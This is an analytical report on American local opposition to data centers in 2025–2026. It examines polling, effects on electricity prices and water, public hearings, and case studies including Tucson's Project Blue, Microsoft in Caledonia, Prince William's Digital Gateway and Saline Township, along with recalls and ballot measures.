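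The UVA National Security Institute concluded in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people judging a data center "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, a researcher at the institute, thinks people are "channeling that resistance into data centers", according to Kutner's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026).

The experiment doesn't establish that much. Random assignment makes it likely that the facility caused the differences between the groups, but a data center differs from a warehouse in its jobs, its electricity and water use and its connection to AI, and the researchers did not vary these features separately. Their results do support a more ordinary explanation, that people accept a facility when they expect it to benefit their town, and they expect little benefit from a data center. That is a judgment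 about data centers, whatever the study's title implies. The distrust of developers could come from the same expectation, as Cole also suggests.

A survey could better separate objections to AI from objections to the building by keeping the building the same and changing only its use. Public First came close to this in its August 2026 poll for ITIF, which found that people were less willing to support data centers for training AI models than for online banking, video streaming and photo storage.

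| Group | Banking, video and photos: support / oppose | AI training: support / oppose | Fall in net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 42% / 24% | 31% / 33% | 20 points |
| Planning to vote Democrat | 41% / 27% | 29% / 41% | 26 points |
| Planning to vote Republican | 54% / 19% | 46% / 24% | 13 points |
| Youngest adults | 41% / 25% | 31% / 38% | 23 points |

Office space for a new AI laboratory needs far less power and water than a data center, but respondents viewed it less favorably than a data center for storing government data. They supported the office space by 34% to 29% and the government data center by 37% to 26%.

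The 20-point difference in ITIF's survey may overstate how much people object to AI itself. ITIF did not specify whether each person rated every purpose or only one, and people who see the purposes side by side may exaggerate the contrast. The question also compares services that respondents use themselves with something that companies do, so part of the difference may reflect usefulness rather than AI. Change Research gave its two descriptions to different groups of voters and found that mentioning AI raised opposition by at most four points.

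POLITICO's January poll found a larger shift. Half of its respondents supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building them, support fell from 49% to 28% among Harris voters and from 36% to 15% among voters undecided about the midterms. The second wording added both Trump and AI, so the poll can't separate their effects. Barry Rabe, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, attributed most of the drop to Trump because it was greatest among Democrats and undecided voters.

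### Why opposition rose while views of AI did not

Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, attributes the growth in opposition during 2026 to "growing concern about AI in general". Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center are evidence against that. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share who wanted more regulation of AI stayed at about two-thirds.

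The summer survey also compared people by how much they use AI:

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to affect the country negatively | Oppose a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy AI users are 25 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect harm from AI, but only four points less likely to oppose a data center. If people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked AI, the second gap should be much larger. However, AI use is an imperfect measure of attitudes toward AI. A more direct test would compare opposition among people who expect AI to do harm and people who expect it to do good, but Annenberg did not report that comparison.

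An unchanged dislike of AI could still have contributed to the rise. Many people who were uneasy about AI in 2025 had heard little about data centers. As the news spread, they could have connected the two without changing their minds about AI. Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, describes such people as believing "that stopping data centers is the way to stop AI development" (Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*). This would explain when opposition rose, but not why heavy users, who were less uneasy about AI, ended up almost as opposed.

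Americans did become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the year to September 2026, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). That concern is about AI but also about electricity, water and land, so it doesn't fit neatly under either explanation.

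Opposition also depends on location. In the Climate Power poll, voters supported building data centers in the United States by 43% to 34% but opposed building them in their own community by 44% to 35%. Changing only the place moved net support by 18 points, about as much as Public First found when it changed the purpose. Someone who objects to AI as such has no obvious reason to mind a data center less because it is in another state, so local burdens must account for a good part of the opposition that developers meet at hearings.

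Most people probably have more than one reason for their view. In the National Security Institute's June survey, close to 80% of supporters and of opponents said that all five factors on its list had influenced them: local quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. A list like that encourages people to say yes to everything, but the result is consistent with the varied open-ended answers Gallup received. Manish Bapna argues in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* that the public is frustrated with how companies build data centers and also distrusts what the buildings are for, and that both problems need attention at once.

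Most of these results fit the explanation that people see a data center as a bad deal for their town. They expect to bear the noise, higher bills and strain on water while the benefits go elsewhere. AI makes the deal look worse, since 59% of voters in the Milltown poll complained that AI's gains would go mainly to corporations. A developer who dealt with every local burden would probably win over some opponents, but not those who would reject the building simply because it is used for AI.

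### How much people know, and how few live near one

Many of the people giving these opinions know little about data centers. In May 2026, 72% of registered voters said they knew what a data center is, 15% said they didn't and 13% were unsure (Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026)). POLITICO tested respondents' knowledge in a January poll. About a quarter didn't know or gave a wrong answer, and 15% chose options such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games or a factory that makes phones. Only 21% were very confident in their answers.

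Some people's answers to polls about data centers seem to conflict. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, surveyed 2,187 people in March and found that about one in ten supported both a national, state or county ban on data centers and a proposed data center in their own county. When asked about a national ban, 45% said they were not sure, which was the most common answer.

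Knowing more about data centers doesn't seem to make people like them more. In Pew's January survey, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*). This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who already oppose data centers have more reason to follow the news. What people have heard may also be wrong.

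Few people have personal experience to go on, since only 8% know for sure that they live near a data center. Bove also gives 8% as the share of *opponents* who live near one, which is a different claim, and the two may have been confused. Pew found that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many people have one nearby without knowing it.

The evidence on whether living near one changes people's minds is mixed:

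- Pew found little difference in opinion between people who live close to a data center and people who don't.
- POLITICO found that 53% of people within a mile of one would support building another, compared with 31% of those 20 or more miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city dwellers have grown used to them.
- The Climate Power poll found that voters in counties with existing data centers resembled voters in general. Rural voters in counties with a *contested* project were more hostile, at 34% favorable and 46% unfavorable, against 39% and 35% nationally.

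POLITICO's result is the outlier, and people who know they live within a mile of a data center are probably a small and unusual group. In Climate Power's figures, hostility seems more closely linked to a public fight over a project than to a finished data center nearby. The fight might have caused the hostility or resulted from it.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so it is the best place to look for the effects of long experience with them. In 2023, 69% of its voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. When the same question was asked in 2026, only 35% did (The Spokesman-Review, reporting a Washington Post–Schar School poll). Familiarity did not prevent the decline, but it may not have caused it either, because opinion was falling across the country at the same time.

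Older data centers are also a poor guide to new ones. Of the data centers operating in February 2026, 87% were in urban areas. Of those planned, 67% were in rural areas and 39% were in counties that had none (Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026)). People who have never noticed a data center in their city can't say much about living beside a campus that covers several square miles.

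### Measured effects on bills, water and jobs

**Electricity prices.** Whether data centers raise bills depends on where and when. US electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, faster than inflation, but storm damage and repairs to old equipment were among the causes. Matthew DeCourcey, a consultant at Charles River Associates, told E&E News that data centers had not yet driven up prices nationally. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states and found that those with faster growth in electricity demand up to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Utilities have large fixed costs for lines and plants, so a new customer that buys a lot of power without requiring much new equipment reduces each ratepayer's share of those costs. Consistent with this, Virginia's energy prices followed the national average closely from 2000 to 2023, while data centers multiplied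 there (HSToday's *Northern Virginia’s Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet Traffic*).

The effect reverses once spare capacity runs out and the utility has to build for the new customer. The clearest case is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to ratepayers. The price for most of the region rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 the following year and about $329 the year after that, when it reached a cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost, nearly two-thirds, to data centers. That figure included data centers that did not exist yet, because the auction covers forecast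 demand, so ratepayers can start paying for a data center before it is built.

Bove reports that Bloomberg found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in neighborhoods near data centers. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, so the bill rises by much less. Backers of Indiana's "80/20" law presented it as a way to make data centers pay most of the costs they create, but the first filing under it still left ratepayers with nearly 40% of those costs (Fortune (2025)).

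National data up to 2024 gave little support to fears of higher bills, but evidence from the PJM region since then gives much more. Data centers' share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to about 4.4%, and could reach 12% by 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

US data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, Fortune also reported. That averages about 47 million gallons a day. By 2030, AI's demand for water could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans, or 2% to 3% of the population. These national totals are modest, but a single site at the upper end of evaporative cooling uses five million gallons a day, which could seriously burden a small town's supply. Ten such sites would exceed the entire industry's 2023 daily average.

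Clark and colleagues think people are right to worry about data centers' electricity use, but that misleading early reporting may have exaggerated fears about water. When asked for their biggest environmental concern, 45% of their respondents chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Noise probably ranks so low because few people live close enough to hear a data center.

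Developers advertise jobs more than any other benefit, but data centers create few permanent ones. Meta would get its largest property tax cut at Hyperion for creating 500 permanent jobs, which works out to $100 million of investment per job. Construction work lasts only a few of the decades that neighbors live with the building.

The public has tended to be generous about the jobs data centers bring. Nearly two-thirds of people in the Harvard survey expected a data center to create long-term jobs. In January 2026, more Americans thought data centers were good for local jobs (25%) than bad (15%), according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*. The Virginia experiment, in which people were half as likely to mention jobs for a data center as for a warehouse, suggests that many now have a more accurate idea of data center employment.

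### Misinformation

The industry's defenders argue that opponents have the facts wrong. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Panic! At the Data Center* attributes the hostility mostly to "misinformation and social panic" and points out that Loudoun County, long the home of the largest data center cluster, is one of the wealthiest counties in the country. Reason magazine's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) says the harms are limited but the hatred is growing anyway. The complaint has also become a campaign message. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested eight arguments for data centers on voters, including one that people have spread many lies about the facilities.

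Part of the complaint is correct. A quarter of the public can't identify what a data center is, national water use is lower than much of the coverage implies, and electricity prices up to 2024 don't show the damage many people assume. Loudoun's wealth is weaker evidence, because residents can resent the noise and the power lines even though data centers bring the county tax revenue. After many years of living with data centers, Northern Virginians are now resisting new ones and have specific requests about how officials should regulate them (Zhang and Siddiki, in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*).

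Residents also object that past average prices don't show what a new campus will do to their own bills. The PJM auctions and Indiana's experience are fair reasons for that worry. A technology policy expert interviewed in The Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026) called concerns about power rates and water legitimate. National figures are irrelevant to people who live beside a noisy site. An interviewee named Olson told Fortune that voters stop thinking about competition with China when their bills go up and their children are sleeping in basements with headphones on.

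Some of the public's mistaken beliefs may help the industry. Some opponents might soften if everyone learned that a typical data center uses less water than they feared, but some supporters might leave if everyone also learned how few people work in one. Developers are also responsible for part of what the public doesn't know. Many data centers go through development in secrecy, according to Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work* (2026), and nondisclosure agreements can keep a site's expected water and energy use from the public, so a resident who overestimates either one may have no official figure to check.

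## How does a local dispute stop or delay a project?

A dispute over a data center usually begins before a board has anything to vote on. The developer already holds an option on the land and has talked to the utility, and a few officials know about the plan. Then residents hear a rumor or notice an item on a planning agenda. Opponents organize, fill a public hearing and press the board to reject the project. The side that loses the vote can go to court, and opponents can also pursue recalls, ballot measures or a moratorium.

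### Secrecy and the first weeks

Residents usually want to know who will run a data center, and often nobody will tell them. In June 2025, Pima County, Arizona, rezoned and sold 290 acres for a data center known only as Project Blue. Neither the buyer, Humphrey's Peak Properties, LLC, of San Francisco, nor the developer, Beale Infrastructure, would operate the site. The operator "will be announced in the future", according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider*.

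Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their plans secret. Landowners ask for more when they learn that a trillion-dollar company is buying, and competitors look for the same land and power. But a rezoning hearing is supposed to settle how much noise, traffic and water use a place can accept, which depends on who will run the building and how. When officials have signed nondisclosure agreements, residents can't tell whether an official doesn't know the answer or isn't allowed to give it, and they start to ask whom the board is working for. A developer can move a building 200 feet farther from the nearest house, but changing the design doesn't remove that suspicion.

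Some local governments now publicize that they haven't signed nondisclosure agreements about data centers. When a data center plan surfaced near Holt, Michigan, in the autumn of 2026, the manager of Delhi Township said officials there "have not, and will not" sign such agreements, according to CBS News' *Delhi Township officials say they knew nothing about Holt-area data center plan*. The project's backers described the township's lack of knowledge as a good thing, saying they wanted residents to hear everything first.

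Residents can organize against a data center even when the company behind it discloses its name, as they did when Microsoft proposed one in Caledonia, Wisconsin.

Communities learn from reading about each other's data center disputes, Fortune (2026) reported. GatherGov, a company that analyzes local meetings, studied 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers and found that groups in different states cited the same few case studies. The stories changed as they spread, so a board may hear an inaccurate account of what happened somewhere else. Many of the boards that opponents face have no rules for data centers, or no zoning at all. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes alliances among opponents that cross party lines.

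### What people say at the hearings

Local governments are discussing data centers more often. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states. Data centers came up in fewer than 1% of meetings in early 2023 and in nearly 10% since March 2026. The share of meetings that covered casinos, drug treatment clinics and sports arenas, which also tend to attract local opposition, stayed roughly flat.

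The largest collection of what residents say at these meetings, American Sentiment, appeared in November 2026. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup in San Francisco, runs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals*. It contains 10,202 public comments, each linked to a video, from 906 meetings of 417 local governments in 2026. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* reports that 90.5% of the comments opposed data centers, 7% were in favor and the rest asked questions. At 73% of the meetings, nobody spoke in favor.

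| Concern | Share of comments | Share of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | 36% | – |
| Quality of life | 34% | – |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 76% |
| Distrust of the company | – | 70% |
| Rushed review | – | 68% |
| Any mention of AI | 21% | – |

Speakers raised lack of transparency almost as often as water. Accusations of corruption were also frequent, and American Sentiment judged them "overwhelmingly false". Secrecy may make such accusations more likely, since people who know officials are withholding something have to guess what it is. The database can't show how many speakers would have supported the same project if the developer had been open about it.

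These figures do not measure public opinion, because people choose whether to comment. Among commenters who took a side, 93% were opposed, while the comparable share in polls from the second half of 2026 was between 60% and 80%. Polls find Democrats more opposed than Republicans, but at the hearings opposition was nearly the same in counties that vote Democratic (92%) and Republican (93%). The database also counts comments rather than people, so an opponent who speaks at several meetings may be counted more than once.

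Opponents are probably more likely to comment because the harms fall on identifiable neighbors, while the tax revenue is spread thinly over everyone. Union workers, who stand to get the construction jobs, are an exception that supports this explanation. They were 79% in favor, though they made only 183 comments.

Four out of five comments did not mention AI, which suggests that people object more to a data center's local burdens than to AI itself. But a zoning board generally has to decide on land-use grounds, so a speaker who wants to win has good reason to talk about wells and leave AI out.

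Rauh and colleagues found that in meetings where only officials discussed data centers, positive remarks outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. In meetings where members of the public did most of the talking, negative remarks outnumbered positive ones by about 60 points. Part of the difference may arise because residents tend to turn up once a project has become controversial. The researchers used an AI model to classify about 10,000 passages. Its labels for tone matched their own in 76% of a test sample, but they rarely confused support with opposition.

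The people who attend a hearing are more hostile to the project than the board's voters as a whole, and board members often started out in favor of it. Some boards give in to the opposition, and others approve the project after a hearing that runs late into the night. Four disputes show what can happen next.

### Refusal by a council: Project Blue in Tucson

The land for Project Blue lay just outside Tucson, near the county fairgrounds. Beale planned up to ten buildings with about two million square feet of space, and a first phase costing $3.6 billion. The data centers would have been the largest customer of both Tucson Electric Power and Tucson Water, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

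Beale needed approval from both Pima County, which owned the land, and the city of Tucson. On June 17, 2025, the county supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone the land and 3–2 to sell it for nearly $21 million. The sale had first passed 4–1, but the board voted again so that one supervisor, Andrés Cano, could change his vote, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Beale wanted Tucson to annex the site and supply it with reclaimed wastewater, and offered more than $100 million for the infrastructure, including about 18 miles of new pipe, according to slides that Beale Infrastructure (2025) prepared for a community meeting.

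Secrecy about the operator hurt Project Blue from the start. Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote* lists it with water use and public health as a cause of the backlash. The operator's identity soon became public. New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations* identified the intended user as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and by August opponents were carrying signs about Amazon.

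On August 6, the city council voted unanimously to end the negotiations and drop the annexation, as Murphy reported for AZBEX, an Arizona construction newsletter. More than 100 opponents in the room gave the council a standing ovation. The city gave up the water investment and, by Beale's estimate, $10 million a year in revenue from the first phase.

The city's refusal did not undo the county's rezoning. In September, the supervisors scheduled a closed session on whether the land sale still bound them after the city's decision, according to *Project Blue Faces Legal Scrutiny as Pima County Revisits $20.8M Land Sale* (Schutte, 2025). The project continued, and Beale redesigned the data center to use air cooling, which takes no water, and promised to match all of its electricity use with renewable energy. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025)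 reported that state utility regulators approved the power agreement 4–1 in early December. On December 16, the supervisors approved a binding agreement on the developer's commitments, again by 3–2. Union members spoke for it, and the No Desert Data Center Coalition spoke against it.

Site work had started by April 2026, though the evidence was modest. *Site Work Begins at Project Blue Data Center Near Houghton and I-10* (Schutte, 2026) describes drone footage of a new gate for construction equipment. Beale has also proposed a second campus of about 600 acres near Marana, northwest of Tucson, more than a mile from the nearest subdivision, according to AZBEX.

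Opposition kept the project out of the city but not out of the region. It almost certainly changed the cooling design, because the city controlled the water. It may also have led Beale's customer, Amazon, to withdraw. Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward* reported that Amazon had apparently withdrawn because of the new cooling design. If so, the council's vote led to the withdrawal partly because Amazon preferred a different design. Opponents had no comparable control over the power supply. The utility wanted the project as a customer, and the state regulators, who answer to voters across Arizona, approved the supply.

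The delay is harder to measure. Eight months passed between the council's vote and the first reports of site work, but Beale would have needed the regulators' approval in any case.

### Withdrawal before a vote: Microsoft in Caledonia

Microsoft wanted to build data centers on 244 acres of farmland in Caledonia, a village in Racine County, Wisconsin, across from a large power plant. The plan, called Project Nova, included three data center buildings and a 15-acre substation, according to Particle's *Microsoft Abandons Caledonia Data Center Site After Resident Backlash*. The project required the village to rezone the land from agricultural to light industrial use.

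Residents set up a website, Stop Project Nova, with warnings about electric bills, grid stability and light pollution. More than 2,000 people signed a petition. Before a village Plan Commission meeting on September 29, 2025, Prescott Balch, a leading opponent, handed out slips of paper with messages for the commissioners (Laude, 2025, *The Moment That May Have Forced Microsoft out of Caledonia*).

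The commission still backed the rezoning that month, by 5–2, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Pulls Plug on Plans for 244-Acre Data Center in Caledonia* (2025). The elected Village Board had the final decision and planned to vote the following month. Microsoft withdrew on October 8, days before that vote. "Based on the community feedback we heard, we have chosen not to move forward," a spokesperson told CBS 58 (*Microsoft ends Caledonia data center plan after resident pushback*). Microsoft also said it would look for another site with the village and the county.

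Microsoft was unusually direct in saying that opposition changed its plans in Caledonia, and the timing supports that explanation. But a company that wanted to remain welcome in the county would also have reason to give it. Microsoft's *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025) called the land a "potential" site that the company had been exploring. Microsoft also had less to lose there than a developer with a single project, because its Fairwater data center in nearby Mount Pleasant was almost finished. The company sometimes changes its plans for reasons other than opposition. It had earlier paused construction on two parts of the Mount Pleasant campus while it considered new designs, according to ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center*.

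Opposition probably decided the matter here by swaying Microsoft rather than the officials. The commission's vote suggests that the company had a reasonable chance of winning. It apparently cared more about its standing in a county where it was already building than about winning a rezoning by a few votes, despite 2,000 signatures against it. Google made a similar choice in September when it withdrew a rezoning request for a 468-acre site in Indianapolis, Gizmodo reported.

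### A lawsuit that voids an approval: Digital Gateway in Prince William County

The Digital Gateway would have been the largest data center development in the world. QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, and Compass Datacenters planned as many as 37 buildings, totaling about 22 million square feet, on some 2,100 acres in Prince William County, Virginia. The land is next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site.

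Some of the Digital Gateway project's first supporters were residents who wanted to sell their land or homes. They approached members of the county board in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). In November 2022, the board changed the county's long-term land-use plan to allow for data centers in the area. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board, saw the data centers as a way for the county to rely less on taxing homes.

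The hearing on the rezonings began on December 12, 2023, lasted 27 hours and ended in a 4–3 vote to approve them. The American Battlefield Trust, which opposed the project, calls the board "lame-duck" because the terms of two members who favored data centers were about to end. In January 2024, the trust, the Oak Valley Homeowners Association and local residents sued.

The opponents argued that the county had failed to give the public proper notice of the hearing, so they did not have to prove that the data centers were a bad idea. The case took two and a half years.

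| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A circuit court judge voids the rezonings |
| November 17, 2025 | The Court of Appeals bars construction while the appeal continues |
| March 31, 2026 | The Court of Appeals unanimously upholds the ruling |
| April 14, 2026 | The county board votes unanimously not to appeal |
| April 30, 2026 | QTS asks the Virginia Supreme Court to hear the case; Compass gives up its own appeal |
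| July 2, 2026 | QTS withdraws its petition and ends the project |

The Court of Appeals found that the county's advertising broke state law and the county's own zoning ordinance, so the three rezonings were never valid (Potomac Local, *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*). The law firm Williams Mullen warned in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026) that mistakes about notice, timing or the availability of documents can undo the approval of even a very large project. It also warned that opponents of major projects will often be able to show standing, the right to bring the case.

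The ruling alone does not explain why the project died, because a county can advertise the hearing correctly, hold it again and take another vote, and the court had left the 2022 land-use plan in place. By 2026, voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, told Northern Virginia Magazine that the new board would not have approved it a second time, and that public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project". Her organization sided with the opponents, but the county's unanimous decision to stop defending the rezonings, after spending at least $1.6 million on them, also suggests that public opposition ended the project.

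Cost was also a factor. After Compass left, QTS had nobody to share the cost of the water and power infrastructure and decided that continuing wasn't worth it, according to unnamed sources in 每经网's *黑石集团旗下QTS终止全球最大数据中心建设* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The infrastructure would have been very expensive. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, estimated that the site would need 3 to 6 GW of power and 14 substations. Its president elsewhere gave a minimum of 2 to 3 GW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Yearslong Data Center Dispute Heads to Virginia Supreme Court*. Even 2 GW is nearly twice the power of the largest AI data center now running.

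The reported reason QTS stopped, that it was left alone with the bill, was a result of the litigation. Even if nobody had sued, the campus might have been smaller or built later, because power on that scale would have been difficult to get.

QTS continues to invest elsewhere in Virginia, including $5 billion in the central part of the state, according to Converge Digest (2026). Wheeler said the county still expects about $550 million in data center revenue in its fiscal 2027 budget, compared with about $65 million in fiscal 2020. That revenue could make it easier for the board to let this project go.

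### A lawsuit that overcomes a refusal: Saline Township

In Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, the developer, Related Digital, sued. It wanted to build a data center for Oracle and OpenAI as part of Stargate, the program that also includes the Abilene site. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning about 575 acres from agricultural to industrial use, according to AI Directory.

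Related Digital and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", Planet Detroit (2025) reported. Zoning is exclusionary when a community's rules unlawfully leave no room for a legitimate use of land. A township of that size has little money for a long case, and losing could mean a data center with no conditions attached. On October 1, after more than two hours in closed session with its lawyers, the board voted 4–1 to settle. The supervisor, Jim Marion, dissented, The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reported.

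The result was a consent judgment, a settlement that a court signs and can enforce. It was filed on October 15, five weeks after the refusal, and let the project proceed with restrictions on how the developer could use the property and $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and a community fund.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, then tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that the township had approved it in secret. According to Planet Detroit, township officials replied that the board had voted in public and that a clerical error made it look otherwise. The Saline Post reported that the lawyer explained the terms after the meeting reopened, which fits the township's version. WEMU's *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected* (2026) reported that a judge rejected Haushalter's challenge on February 20, 2026. The closed meeting had still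 given opponents a new grievance after they lost on the main question.

The more serious threat to the project came from its financing. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the data center was "in limbo" because talks with Blue Owl, an asset manager that also invested in Meta's Hyperion, had stalled over debt terms and possible delays. Related Digital denied any problem, according to Michigan Public (2025). Local opposition may have been one source of the feared delays, but the report does not connect the two. By April 2026, the developer had its financing, with Blackstone as a partner, and major construction was under way, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). Blackstone joined the project even though a local board had refused it, and shortly before one of Blackstone's own companies abandoned Prince William.

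State regulators approved the power supply in December 2025, so it was not an obstacle. According to Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, Related Digital formally broke ground in June 2026 on a 250-acre campus priced at $16 billion. Earlier figures were $7 billion and $10 billion.

The township still had to decide on the project's July request for a tax break worth $147 million. *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the board granted one about a ninth as large. Although the board couldn't refuse the building, the amount it withheld was worth several times as much to the public as the $14 million in the settlement.

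On October 2, John James, the Republican candidate for governor, spoke at a campaign stop outside the Saline Township data center site (Jackson, 2026, *Governor’s race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project*).

### When opposition ends a project, moves it or changes its terms

Four well-known disputes suggest that the local vote alone is a poor guide to whether a project goes ahead. Tucson's council and Saline's board both refused data centers that are going ahead anyway. In Caledonia and Prince William, the local votes went in the developer's favor, but neither project survived. These cases don't quite fit the general rule in Spotlight PA (2026) that projects falter without local support, though four disputes can't show how often the outcome differs from the vote.

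A dispute is more likely to stop a project when the developer still needs something that only opponents' allies can give. The Digital Gateway needed a new rezoning, and only a board that voters had elected partly to stop the project could grant it. QTS had no other way to build there. Project Blue needed city water until Beale found a design that didn't use it. Related Digital also needed a rezoning, but it could ask a court to override the township's refusal, and the township couldn't afford to fight the case.

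Companies tend to move a project in response to opposition when they have somewhere else to build and a reputation to protect in the area. That describes Microsoft better than Beale, whose name few people in Tucson knew before 2025. A withdrawal may therefore add little to the national total of lost construction, if the company builds the same capacity a few miles away.

When opponents can't stop a project, they can still make it cost more or take less from the public. Tucson's refusal led to a data center that uses no water for cooling, but the city lost the reclaimed-water pipeline it would have gained. Saline's board kept most of a tax break. These gains came from bodies that still had a decision to make after the main fight, so opponents who stop after the rezoning hearing may give up their remaining influence.

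A long dispute is harder on the developer than on its opponents. The plaintiffs in Prince William only had to keep their case going while board members, a partner and finally QTS dropped out. A developer has to keep its land, lenders and customer for as long as the dispute lasts, and Saline's financing scare shows that lenders were already asking about delays. Opponents therefore have a reason to sue even when a court is unlikely to forbid construction.

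## How does local opposition become state policy and election results?

When one council refuses a data center, the developer can apply in the next county, where residents have to organize from scratch. In 2026, opponents sought decisions that would apply to more than one site. They voted out officials who had approved data centers, put measures to limit construction on local ballots, and pressed governors and legislatures to pause it statewide.

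### Voting out the officials

On March 30, 2026, the city council of Festus, Missouri, approved rules for a $6 billion data center that the developer CRG Clayco planned on 360 acres. Eight days later, four of the council's eight members were on the ballot, and all four lost to candidates who ran against the data center and for more openness, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). One of them, Brian Wehner, had voted against the rules, though he had supported earlier steps. Voters were probably judging how the council had treated them as well as the final vote. Opponents had obtained records in which city officials called them "uneducated", and Dan Moore, one of the winners, cited transparency as well as the project itself as causes of the result.

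The election did not stop the data center. Mayor Sam Richards had already signed a contract with the developer and told KMOX it was "set in stone". Opponents collected signatures to recall him and three of the remaining council members, but on June 8 the council voted 4–3 against each recall election, as Carbery reported in *Festus City Council derails recalls*. At least one of the four newcomers did not vote for the recall elections, since only three members did. A resident then asked a court to order the elections, according to Stetina's *Resident asks court to compel Festus council to call recall election*.

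One seat on the Festus City Council had been empty since April 13 (Carbery, 2026, *Festus City Council seat remains open six months later*), so the newcomers could have outvoted the other three members if they had stayed together. But on September 28, the council authorized engineering work on the city's water system for the data center (Carbery, *City Council OKs engineering work tied to data center development*). New members had more effect in Prince William County, where the developers needed the board's vote again.

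On the same day as the Festus election, the mayor of nearby Pacific lost after a dispute over a data center there, and voters in Independence, across the state, removed council members who had backed tax breaks for a data center for the cloud company Nebius (KBIA, 2026). In November, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported a Meta data center of up to 1.4 GW (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

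*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that candidates in several states have publicly blamed their defeats on their support for a data center. A losing candidate's explanation is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, but other politicians may still act on it.

### Turning one dispute into a general rule

Voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, banned data centers in June 2026 after a dispute over a single project, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The mayor called the result a landslide. The project was no longer going ahead by the time of the vote, but the ban means residents won't have to fight the next proposal.

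Opponents can also target a project's public financing. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, north of Milwaukee, the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion data center with OpenAI and Oracle. The project includes a $458 million tax increment financing district, in which the city pays for roads, pipes and other development costs with the extra property tax that the development later brings in. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, gathered 1,000 signatures for a rule requiring voter approval of any such district above $10 million. The rule passed on April 7 with 66% of the vote, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

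The rule did not affect the existing project. Business groups had sued the city over the referendum, and the judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could invalidate the result. City officials largely agreed with the business groups but said they had to put the question to voters.

Ohio campaigners proposed a state constitutional amendment banning new data centers with a peak load above 25 MW, and needed more than 413,000 signatures by July 1. Ohioans did not vote on a statewide ban in November. However, the towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury all banned data centers using more than 25 MW, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

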